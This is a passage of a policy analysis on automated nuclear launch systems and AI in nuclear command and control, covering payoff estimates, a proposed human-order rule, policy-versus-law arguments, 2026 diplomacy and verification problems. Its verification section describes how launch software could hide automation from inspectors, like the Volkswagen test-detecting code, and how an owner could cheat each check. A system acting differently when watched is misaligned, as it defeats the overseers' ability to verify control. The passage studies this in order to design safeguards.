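Suppose two nuclear-armed states each choose whether to automate. The annual risks here are invented for illustration. A secure state faces a 0.10% risk of deliberate attack. Automation would strengthen deterrence and cut this to 0.09%, but would add a 0.02% risk of accidental war. A state with a vulnerable arsenal faces a 0.50% risk of attack, which automation would cut to 0.20% while adding the same 0.02%. An accidental war would hit both countries, so each also bears a 0.02% risk if the other automates.

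| Total annual risk of nuclear war | If the rival holds back | If the rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Secure state holds back | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Secure state automates | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Vulnerable state holds back | 0.50% | 0.52% |
| Vulnerable state automates | 0.22% | 0.24% |

The secure state is safer if it does not automate, whatever its rival does. It would prefer that the rival not automate either, but building its own machine does not reduce the danger from the rival's. The vulnerable state has the opposite incentive, because automating cuts its risk by more than half, even if its rival refrains.

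So if a secure state faces a vulnerable one, the vulnerable one will probably automate, which puts the secure state's risk at 0.12%. Automating in response would raise that risk to 0.13%. The secure state could bring it back to 0.10% by making its rival feel safe enough not to automate, for example by giving up weapons designed to destroy the rival's missiles.

The 0.02% is close to the earlier false-alarm estimate for a machine that waits for nuclear explosions, which was 0.24% per decade, or about 0.024% a year. For a machine that fires on warning and lets through 5% of false alarms, the same calculation gives about 1.2% a year. That machine would be a bad choice even for the vulnerable state, because it would raise the state's total risk from 0.50% to 1.40%.

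The vulnerable state's temptation therefore depends on what is vulnerable. The 0.02% figure might be about right if only its leaders are at risk, but it is far too low if its missiles are at risk too, because the machine would then have to fire on warning.

### Where the argument breaks

The conclusion depends most on how little a secure state gains from automation. Holding back lowers its risk of war by only 0.01 percentage points a year, or one war in 10,000 years. If automation cut the risk of attack to 0.07% instead of 0.09%, the secure state would do better to automate.

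The phrase "whatever its rivals do" also needs qualifying. If automation prevents one deliberate attack in ten, as in the table, it prevents more wars than it causes once the risk of attack exceeds 0.20% a year. A rival emboldened by its own dead hand might push the risk that high.

The argument would also be weaker if the owner switched the machine on only in a crisis. Deliberate attacks are presumably most likely during a few weeks of crisis, so the machine could provide much of the deterrence with less exposure to false alarms, although false alarms in those weeks could be harder to dismiss.

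Even if the figures are right, they only give a secure state a reason not to automate, and a sensible government could act on that reason every year without a law. Binding helps if a later government would otherwise automate by mistake, but it does harm if the arsenal has become vulnerable by then. On these figures, a vulnerable state that had barred itself from automating would face a risk of 0.50% a year instead of 0.22%, an increase of 0.28 percentage points. A secure state that automated by mistake would raise its risk by 0.01 points, so one year of being wrongly bound would add as much risk as 28 years of wrongly automating.

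Depp and Scharre would answer that the state should make its arsenal safe again, which would remove the need for a machine. This is a good answer if the state can do so in time. A stronger answer is that a frightened government might not build the careful machine in the table. If it built one that fired on warning, a secure state's risk would rise from 0.10% to about 1.3% a year. Preventing one such year would outweigh four years of being wrongly bound. The best reason to bind is therefore to stop a rushed and dangerous system, and the difference between 0.10% and 0.11% matters much less.

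### Binding oneself not to act

A dead hand commits a state to retaliate, like Schelling's driver who throws away the steering wheel, whereas a ban on automated launch commits it to restraint. The ban is worth adopting even if rivals don't believe the state will keep it.

If a state builds a dead hand and its rival thinks it is a bluff, the machine deters nobody but is just as likely to malfunction. The rival's disbelief raises a secure state's risk only from 0.11% to 0.12%, but it raises a vulnerable state's risk from 0.22% to 0.52%.

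Now suppose the secure state has renounced the machine and its rival doesn't believe that either. The state's risk stays at 0.10% because, although it has reassured no one, it has no machine that could start a war by accident. If disbelief leads the rival to automate, that adds 0.02%. This comparison with self-restraint is an inference from Schwartz and Horowitz's theory, not one they make themselves.

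The two promises are also hard to keep at different times. A dead hand has to retaliate when its owner might desperately want to call it off. A secure state that has renounced automation only has to keep doing what is already safest for it, though its promise comes under strain if it starts to doubt that its forces would survive an attack.

### Reassurance and norms

Depp and Scharre think the United States could influence other nuclear powers by renouncing nuclear-armed drones and publicly explaining why they are dangerous. The United States has already done something similar with anti-satellite weapons that create debris. Guerra sees a law on human control as a way to build confidence with China. China has made nuclear talks conditional on American concessions over Taiwan, but Congress could pass the law without making any. She also expects the law to set a standard for other countries.

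A norm can work by pressing the states that don't follow it to explain why. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, which Kimball quotes, urging nuclear powers to publish policies under which AI in their command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". A country with a binding rule would have done more than the resolution asks, and its diplomats could ask others why they hadn't done the same.

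Two of the 2023 bill's sponsors, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, tried something like this in September 2026, when they asked President Trump to get a commitment from Xi Jinping that people would stay in control of launch decisions. According to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026), their letter called on China to follow a principle that they said already governed American policy. A Chinese diplomat could have replied that the American principle was only a "should" in a policy statement, which would not be possible if the United States had a real ban. Two months later, Treasury Secretary Bessent reported that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement, but nothing public links this to the letter.

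Reassurance is harder to achieve than the argument suggests. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) draw lessons from three American and Soviet initiatives. They advise a state that wants its rivals to reciprocate to choose measures that are hard to reverse and involve enough sacrifice to show that it is serious. But the case for binding now assumes that a state would give up little by doing so, and renouncing a weapon it never planned to build is weak evidence that it is serious.

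The state could make its promise more convincing by making it hard to break, for example by building launch circuits that need a person to close them. It could also tell rivals privately before announcing anything. Bidgood and Revill recommend this because rivals would then be less likely to dismiss the promise as propaganda, but they still expect little reciprocation while the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals and some are enlarging them.

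The British survey experiments don't offer much support either. Automation added little to the alarm that an explicit nuclear threat had already caused, so removing the automation might not have calmed people much.

A secure state benefits from binding itself even if no other state follows, because it avoids the risk from its own autonomous system. Reassurance and norms matter more for the remaining 0.02% risk, which comes from the rival's system.

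### What a good rule would contain

No current proposal covers everything a rule would need, so the design here combines several and fills the gaps. The central sentence could read: "The state will not build, test or deploy any system that can launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or choose its target, unless an authorised person orders that particular strike at the time."

Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would break this rule, because the president chooses the responses long before the attack. A British submarine captain who opens a letter of last resort would comply with it, because he makes the final decision himself. The rule should also say that failing to object does not count as an order. The US Congress set a precedent in the 1980s when it passed a law requiring an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences, and Depp and Scharre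 suggest using that law as a model for nuclear weapons.

The Senate committee's draft bans AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate" a launch or detonation. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would ban the use of AI "to execute" one, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. Read literally, "execute" might cover a computer that only carries out a president's order but miss one that decides to launch and passes the order to a human crew. The committee's wording better addresses the second case, which is the more serious danger.

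A rule that mentions only AI would also be too narrow. Horowitz and colleagues point out that nuclear forces have for decades used older software that follows fixed "if this, then that" instructions written by programmers. A dead hand could run on such software alone, so the rule should apply to any automatic system.

Drones need their own rule because a state may send one on patrol without having decided to strike. Depp and Scharre would keep nuclear weapons off all uncrewed vehicles that can return to base. The new American B-21 bomber will be able to fly some missions without a crew. In 2016 the general in charge of the bomber force said it would always have a crew when carrying nuclear weapons, but that was never official policy. A state can also lose control of a drone. In 2011 Iran obtained an American stealth drone after its operators lost contact with it over Afghanistan. Guerra suggests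 international rules requiring autonomous weapons to shut down if they lose contact with their controllers. That would be a sensible backup, though the software it depends on might fail too.

#### Which stage to ban

Greene would ban research and development as well as deployment. A state needs some research, though, to understand how such systems fail and what its rivals may be building. Research on automated launch also looks much like research on early warning. But a ban on deployment alone would come too late, since a government could finish and test a system and then switch it on during a crisis.

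The state should ban anyone from building a connection between automatic decision software and launch equipment, even for a test, but allow studies and simulations. If fixed instructions are enough to run a dead hand, the software may be the easier part to build. Connecting it to the missiles takes longer and is harder to hide from the state's own inspectors. The ban would turn the physical separation that the Arms Control Association recommends into a binding rule.

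#### Exceptions

The rule should allow machines to carry out a human order, steer a missile after launch or block a launch. It should not include an exception for the president's death, because that is the situation a dead hand is designed for. Officers given authority in advance could order a launch in that case.

Decision support is a harder case. Kimball wants to forbid AI from choosing targets for war plans or working out new ones during a nuclear war. Software that only gives advice can still do harm. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and it contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983, when Soviet forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise.

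But the payoff argument doesn't justify a complete ban on such software. According to Horowitz and colleagues, well-designed automation could also prevent accidents and give leaders more time. It makes more sense to allow decision support under strict review. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) moves in this direction by listing any use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence". Guerra suggests keeping early warning separate from the command system and having a person carry information between them, a safeguard that the rule itself could include.

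#### Reporting

Bidgood and Revill advise a state to show publicly that it is keeping its promise, whether or not rivals respond or even believe it. The state could publish a yearly statement that every launch still needs a human order, and give the evidence to a few legislators with security clearance, since it could not safely show its code to rivals. Kimball wants nuclear powers to report regularly to an international group of government experts on how they use AI in command systems.

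The Senate draft already contains some useful provisions. Liang reports that it would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require autonomous weapons to keep records of how they select targets. A similar record for nuclear warning systems would help replace the invented numbers in the table with real ones. The draft would also require the Pentagon's testing office to check that covered systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

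#### Conditions for exit

A rule without an exit could leave a state bound after its arsenal had become vulnerable. But Bidgood and Revill warn that a sudden reversal can be destabilising, so leaving should be slow and public. The state could require a legislative vote and a year's notice, which is longer than most crises last. Before the vote, the government would have to show that its second-strike capability was in serious danger and that it couldn't fix this by hiding or dispersing its forces.

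A state should not drop its pledge not to automate just because a rival has automated. In Greene's imagined future, the United States does so after Russia and China automate, but their automation alone doesn't make American submarines easier to find. As long as the submarines stay hidden, automating in response would only add another way for a war to start by accident.

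## The case for keeping human control as policy, not law

Many officials and analysts want people to decide on nuclear use but see no need for a binding rule. They would keep human control as a policy, which a government can adjust as technology and threats change, and they would use AI widely in the rest of nuclear command and control. This is roughly the American approach today.

The strength of the case for relying on policy depends on what a law would forbid. A broad ban would keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, while a narrow rule would only stop machines from launching a nuclear weapon, or choosing its target, without a person's order. The case against a broad ban is very strong, but most of it doesn't apply to the narrow rule.

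### Banning something nobody plans

One argument against a law is that it would forbid something nobody wants to do. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, sees no serious proposal to let a computer decide to launch, and in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) he calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a "misleading caricature". Ford, a senior arms control official in the first Trump administration, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that he expects national leaders to guard this decision more jealously than any other, though he makes a possible exception for North Korea. In ChinaTalk's discussion, Pranay Vaddi said that a Pentagon spokesperson had recently denied any plan to give the decision to AI.

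Lin slightly overstates this, since Lowther and McGiffin had published a step-by-step design for automatic retaliation the year before. But no government is known to have adopted it, which is a good reason to act now, while a ban requires little sacrifice and there are no contractors or officers to fight it.

Chris McGuire recalled that in mid-2021, when he worked at the White House, he suggested a statement that the United States would not use AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do that. He thinks the statement got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because the officials "had bigger fish to fry". They would probably have fought it much harder if they had already been building such a system.

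The redundancy argument also counts against the existing pledges. If nobody plans to automate, they are as redundant as a law would be, yet Lin calls them "useful and helpful" and wants them to go further.

### What AI could do for a president

Supporters of the policy approach worry more that a law would block useful software. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams made an early case that AI could strengthen nuclear stability in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021). Depp and Scharre, who want strict limits on automated launch, agree that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning. Messmer takes a similar view in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) but adds that governments first need to understand the risks better.

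US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, has already decided to use AI. Its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". He added that AI would stay "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans" (quoted in Peters, 2026, *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*). His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current modernisation tasks (Salem, *STRATCOM*).

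The most common claim is that AI would give leaders more time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that software which recognises a launch sooner could "buy back time" for careful thought. In November 1979, officers took six minutes to establish that satellite data did not confirm the attack on their screens. If software had done this in one minute, a president who otherwise had ten minutes to decide would have had up to fifteen.

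But a military can also use faster software to act faster. Ford cites a report that an operator using Project Maven, a Pentagon program that identifies targets, could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, up from 30 without it. At that rate, the average time for each decision falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. Cotton's word "accelerate" could describe either outcome.

The most convincing benefit is probably finding faults in a country's own equipment. Agahi describes software that looks for unusual patterns in sensor readings that may point to a malfunction. In June 1980 the false missile counts changed at random, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks. A program that compared the screens could have flagged the mismatch within seconds. Such a program would sometimes flag a working sensor, which would waste time in a real attack, but it could not start a war by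 itself.

AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This partly answers the objection that no data on real attacks exist. Countries test missiles often enough for software to learn what a launch looks like, though not whether it is part of an attack.

Combining data from many sensors is less certain to help. Lin thinks an AI system doing this would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 false alarm for a real attack, because a realistic exercise simulates all the data that a real attack would produce. That would be true of software that saw only the exercise data, but the radar sites were reporting no attack, so software connected directly to them might have caught the mistake.

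Ford is mainly interested in the options a president receives. He believes the menu of prepared strikes is quite limited, and that staff could hardly change it in a few minutes if the president wanted to spare some targets and add others. AI might work out these alternatives and estimate how many civilians each would kill. Ford accepts a president with days to think and a large staff might do better, but a president facing incoming missiles will have neither.

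Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would go further and have AI predict how an enemy will react. In his example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that China does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Peters would treat these figures as one input among several.

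Lin offers tests that help separate good uses of AI from bad ones. An application is less risky if mistakes do little harm, people have time to review its output, they can check that output against known facts, and the rest of the system still works when the AI fails. Fault detection does fairly well on these tests. Peters's model does badly, because nobody could check whether 10% was the right figure for a nuclear strike on Guam, and a president might still rely on it. Lin specifically warns against using AI to judge intent.

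Lin suggests using AI for more mundane tasks, such as predicting which missile parts are about to fail and helping to screen the people who have access to nuclear weapons. Vaddi thinks AI could even reduce the number of weapons a country needs. If the United States isn't sure where in a forest a mobile missile launcher is hidden, it might have to assign two or three warheads to it. A conventional weapon that circled nearby and struck quickly could do the job instead. But the launcher's owner would then have more reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so more reason to automate.

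Whatever these uses are worth, a narrow rule would allow all of them, because none requires a machine that can launch a nuclear weapon.

### Where a broad ban goes wrong

A broad ban would stop many uses of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). McGuire worked for the commission that recommended in 2021 that only people should authorise nuclear use. He complains that others misstate this recommendation as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong".

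The boundaries of these systems are also hard to draw. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many other military networks feed into them or could. Scharre and Depp report progress in using AI to protect nuclear command systems from hackers, and a broad ban would end that work. Lin points out that staff almost certainly write their reports with software that suggests how to finish a word. This software also counts as AI in nuclear command and control, so a carelessly worded law would forbid it.

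A law that banned "AI" might cover less each year as people came to see today's AI as ordinary software. Horowitz notes that people once thought a computer would have to be intelligent to win at chess, but when one did, they called it programming. The narrow rule in the previous section avoids this problem because it covers any automatic system.

"Autonomous" can be just as hard to define. Ford observes that a ship's defensive gun, when switched to automatic, selects which incoming missiles to shoot at, and that even a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon. Groves (2015), in *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.'s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons*, made a similar complaint about proposals to ban autonomous weapons in general. He thought the Pentagon's directive was enough and that a ban would give up capabilities nobody had yet explored.

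Groves also wrote that countries very rarely ban a weapon in advance. His one example was the international ban on using lasers to blind enemy soldiers permanently, which does not cover blinding as a side effect of other military uses. But this example supports a narrow rule, because governments were able to ban the weapon early by defining one purpose to rule out and leaving other lasers alone.

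The 2023 bill in Congress used the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no settled definition. Lin still prefers it to "in the loop", which he considers too easy to satisfy. He imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. A person makes the final decision, but has only the machine's output to go on. A vague phrase can help in a policy by making officials think about such cases, but it is a weakness in a statute because officials have to know whether they are complying.

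A narrow rule can set a simpler test by requiring only that an authorised person order the particular strike at the time. A president who approves whatever the machine recommends, as in Lin's example, would pass that test, so review and training would have to address the problem. The two approaches can therefore work together, with a law for the launch decision and a more flexible policy for the software that informs it.

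### Keeping future options open

Another argument for policy over law is that nobody knows how good AI will become. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, when the hype exceeds what it can do. Later they may trust it too little, when it has become better than they think. A law passed during the early hype might still be in force by then.

Jordan Schneider, who hosted the ChinaTalk discussion, compared this with driverless cars, which he would now always choose over an average human driver. Vaddi agreed that AI might overtake analysts at much of their work, but said that using nuclear weapons is "inherently a political decision". The comparison is also weak because driverless cars can be tested on many ordinary journeys, whereas no country has ever faced a nuclear missile attack on which to test a launch system.

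The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* supports a middle course in which states ban fully autonomous nuclear weapons "until the technology is better understood and proven" but adopt AI elsewhere. This answers much of the objection, though governments would have to agree on what counted as proof.

Even a narrow rule might deprive countries of useful future weapons. Horowitz notes that a country with few nuclear weapons could put some on uncrewed aircraft or submarines that stayed out for months, which might make its retaliation more reliable. Vaddi imagines a president approving a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then finding the individual targets. No American nuclear weapon works this way, but he thinks people might see benefits in it 30 years from now. A rule that covered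 only the decision to launch might allow these weapons, but one that also covered the choice of target would forbid the kind Vaddi describes.

Ford raises the hardest case, damage limitation, in which a country already in an all-out nuclear war tries to destroy as many of the enemy's remaining weapons as possible before they can be fired. Speed matters most then, and Ford sees "some logic" in letting AI run the attack, much as a ship's crew switches its defensive gun to automatic when missiles are approaching. The false-alarm argument is much weaker here, because the person who switches the system on already knows that the war is real.

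However, the country would have to build the system in peacetime, and its rivals would see a machine designed to destroy their missiles quickly, which would give them a reason to fire early or to automate. The machine could also wreck an attempt at a ceasefire, the kind of human bargaining that Ford doubts AI can handle. If the machine were allowed to act only in wars that had already begun, it would need a reliable signal that one had, and if that signal came from sensors, the false-alarm problem would return.

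Under the invented figures in the previous section, one year with a rushed automated system that fires on warning does more harm than four years under a law that wrongly prevents automation. If both mistakes would last equally long, someone who prefers a policy to a law has to believe that a real need to automate is more than four times as likely as a rushed system.

Horowitz gives some reasons to think that a rushed autonomous system is unlikely. Militaries want their systems to work and like to control their most destructive weapons, and leaders avoid limiting their own choices. But if he is right, they will also rarely want to automate for good reasons, which makes the option to automate less valuable. A statute wouldn't remove that option completely, since Congress could repeal it. Its main drawback is the delay before engineers could start building, which matters most if a threat appears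 suddenly.

### The president's powers

In the United States, a statute might also conflict with the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. A president could argue that Congress may decide which weapons to buy, but not how to use them in war. In 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* asked Correll whether the president should be the only person who can authorise nuclear use, and he answered "Yes."

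But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to raise armies, maintain a navy, make rules for the armed forces and control their funding. In 1804 the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship on the president's orders during an undeclared war with France. Congress had authorised the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but this ship was sailing from a French port. In 1952 the Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

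Neither case involved a decision about how to fight a battle, so they don't settle the matter. But they suggest Congress has stronger authority to ban building a system than to ban using one that already exists. Congress has long told the military which nuclear weapons it must keep and which it may not develop, and a ban on connecting automatic decision software to missiles would be a similar rule.

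A narrow rule would also leave most of the president's authority intact. He could still order a strike, refuse to order one, or give officers advance authority to retaliate. He would lose only the power to hand the decision to a machine. A president might claim that this power is also part of command, and no court has ruled on the question. That objection would be much stronger against a law that required Congress or a second official to approve each launch.

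The more likely problem is political. Presidents often sign defence acts while declaring that they will interpret certain sections in line with their constitutional powers. Such a declaration would give rivals a reason to doubt the ban, even though the ban would remain law.

### Keeping rivals guessing

Freedom to automate might also deter rivals from automating. The argument is that Russia has less to gain from building another dead hand if it knows the United States could respond with its own. A legal ban would remove that threat.

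The payoff table in the previous section suggests that the threat would rarely work. A rival's machine added only 0.02 percentage points to a state's annual risk of war, so the threat would deter only a state that expected to gain less than that from automating. It would also not be very credible, because a secure state that carried it out would raise its own risk. The United States could instead respond in ways that a narrow rule allows, such as hiding its forces better or adding more ways to transmit a launch order.

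A related argument is that uncertainty deters. In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Correll argued against a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, saying it would remove "a necessary degree of ambiguity" that helps to deter large conventional, chemical and biological attacks. Someone could make the same argument against a promise never to automate.

A promise never to strike first limits when a president may use nuclear weapons, while a rule on automated launch only requires a person to make the decision. The United States has also already given up most of the ambiguity about automated launch by stating publicly that it will keep a human in the loop. A leader who wanted rivals to wonder whether a machine controlled American missiles would have to withdraw that policy too.

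## The case for restraint only by mutual agreement

The last of the four positions is that a nuclear power should give up autonomous nuclear weapons only if its rivals give them up too. Unlike self-restraint, a joint limit would address the danger that a rival's machine might start a war by mistake. It would also spare a government from explaining why it had renounced a weapon that Russia or China might still build.

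Hardly anyone openly argues that states should restrain themselves only by mutual agreement. Greene, who wants a joint ban, also calls the American pledge of 2022 a valuable first step. But he explains that governments hesitate to go further by themselves because they don't want to lose the advantage of adopting a technology first, or be locked out of it after an enemy has adopted it.

### Proposals for a joint ban

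In 2023 Greene proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five recognised nuclear powers, lead negotiations on a ban on research and development of semi-autonomous and fully autonomous nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China would talk first, and Britain and France would join once the three had shown they wanted an agreement. UN talks on autonomous weapons in general had begun in 2014 but had produced only eleven guiding principles, which states could abandon at will.

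Such a ban would require more of Russia than of the other major powers. Greene describes Perimeter as semi-autonomous, so Moscow might have to give up a system it may still use.

Greene cites the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents, which the superpowers agreed to despite deep distrust. But the test ban shows how much depends on verification. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, largely because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven a year and the Soviets were offering three. Research on launch software would be much harder to detect than an underground explosion.

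In September 2026, Brookings published a narrower set of proposals in *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings gave an American view, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University gave a Chinese one. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Jiang wants explicit red lines to stop AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system.

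The rules on cyberattacks fill a gap in the existing pledges. A program that broke into a nuclear command system might set off a dead hand, or the automatic strike that North Korea's law calls for, without taking control of any missiles.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for incidents involving AI, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental or unauthorised. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing hotline is much use. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News, but neither has publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals.

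Another Chinese researcher, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, proposes building on the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi. In his chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, he suggests that Washington and Beijing encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and then promote it at the United Nations. All three have already made their own statements, so the main gain would be common wording. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic. He wants both sides to review weapon systems and conflict scenarios step by step to find red lines they could accept.

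Su and colleagues also recommend starting with easy goals, such as identifying which features of AI systems each side finds destabilising. Kimball, who would prefer a binding agreement, also suggests technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" in command systems, similar to the tripwires described earlier.

Larger forums have produced wide support but no obligations. At the 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, 60 of about 100 countries endorsed human control over nuclear use, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems isn't binding either, so voting for it would not have obliged any nuclear power to change its systems.

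### Official talks in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The same month, American officials met Russian and Chinese teams in Geneva. A senior US official said the natural next step was to involve all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, according to Arab News' *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue*. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied that it was "not fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to join three-way talks.

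In May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without agreeing on a final document. The chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Individual countries had made statements on AI in their reports, but without a final document the conference added no joint commitment.

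Trump and Xi made more progress on AI than on nuclear weapons. Before they met in Beijing in May, the American think tank CNAS (2026) urged Trump to move discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. At the meeting, the two leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Trump said he also raised "denuclearization" and received a very positive response, but the Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

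In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither includes enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to improve communication and transparency between rivals.

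In November, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent, the United States and China reached an understanding that people must be involved in major military actions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work. The same week, Xi joined Trump and Putin in promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, nine months after Shen had rejected three-way talks. But Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has only two sentences on the subject. The major powers held talks on AI and talks on nuclear weapons in 2026, but there is no public sign that they negotiated over automated launch.

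Perry World House is still fairly hopeful. Militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to systems that will keep changing for years. AI also comes largely from private companies, whose testing standards are partly public and therefore easier to cite in an agreement than those of secret government programmes. That could help with rules for decision support, which may run on commercial models, but it would help much less with rules for a launch system running on secret code.

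### Why verification is hard

Traditional arms control relies on counting objects. New START allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and each side could monitor silos, bomber bases and submarine ports by satellite. But whether a missile needs a human order to launch depends largely on software and wiring, so satellite images can't distinguish a missile that a machine can fire from one that only a crew can fire.

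Inspectors would have to look inside the command system, which is among the most secret things a state has. Someone who knew how a launch order travels, and how crews check that it is genuine, might be able to block or forge one. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Perry World House cites, argue that this kind of problem explains why arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. With launch systems, there may be no level of access that does both. A thorough inspection could even give a state more reason to automate, by making it fear that it could no longer retaliate.

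Cryptography could help a little. A state could give its rival a "hash" of its launch software, a short string of characters calculated from the code. Any change to the code would change the hash. Inspectors could later recalculate the hash at a control post to confirm that the software was the same, without reading it. But they would not know what the code did, or whether another computer was running different software.

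A hidden switch could also defeat a test. Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they were running. The cars passed official tests for years, until researchers in West Virginia measured their emissions on ordinary roads. A launch system could similarly wait for a human order only while inspectors were watching. Nobody could test it under real conditions, because that would require a real nuclear attack.

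Even an accurate inspection would soon be out of date. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. Neither could check that the other had done so, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. A ban on automated launch that depended only on software settings would be just as easy to reverse.

### What a rival could check

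Some evidence is easier to share than code, though the owner could get around each kind of check.

| What a rival checks | What it could learn | How the owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Launch procedures | Which people have to act, and in what order | Keep a second set secret |
| Crewed control posts | Whether people are on duty | Staff posts that the system doesn't need |
| Exercises | Whether a missile flies without its crew acting | Leave the automatic part out |
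| Hardware interlocks | Whether a circuit stays open until people close it | Add another route to the missile |
| Data exchanges | What the owner reports about tests, faults and false alarms | Leave things out |
| Demonstrations by the owner | What the system does when it loses contact with leaders | Program it to recognise a demonstration |

If a country withdrew the crews from its missile fields but kept the missiles ready to fire, a rival would have good reason to suspect automation. Keeping the crews in place would be much weaker evidence of human control, since they may have nothing essential to do.

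Exercises can reveal more if observers know what to look for. American intelligence watched the Perimeter exercise of 1984 without understanding it. Since 1988 an agreement has required Washington and Moscow to notify each other at least a day before launching a long-range ballistic missile, which gives each side time to prepare its sensors. Sharing data has been harder. In 2000 the two countries agreed to set up a joint early-warning centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

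Hardware interlocks offer the best evidence, because inspectors can examine a physical gap in a circuit without seeing any code, and closing the gap across a whole force takes time. Perimeter's command rockets can send a launch order directly to the missiles, bypassing any lock in the crew's bunker, so the gap would have to be on the missile itself. Most silos have no crew on site, so someone would have to travel to each one before a launch. That would make launch on warning impossible, and a state that depended on it would refuse the interlocks.

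The number of inspections matters too. Suppose a country has 400 silos and has secretly altered some of them, and inspectors visit 18 at random each year. If they can recognise an altered silo when they see one, the chance that they find at least one in a year is roughly:

1 − (1 − share altered)^18

Inspectors have about an 85% chance of finding at least one altered silo if the country has altered 40, but only about a 17% chance if it has altered four. Under an ordinary limit on numbers that would be acceptable, because four extra missiles hardly change the balance between two large arsenals. But four missiles that can fire by themselves are enough to start a nuclear war by accident. If the automatic launch system were in a central computer, inspectors could visit every silo and miss it.

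These checks could make a secret system more expensive to hide and slower to switch on, but they could not prove that a state had none.

### When approval is not control

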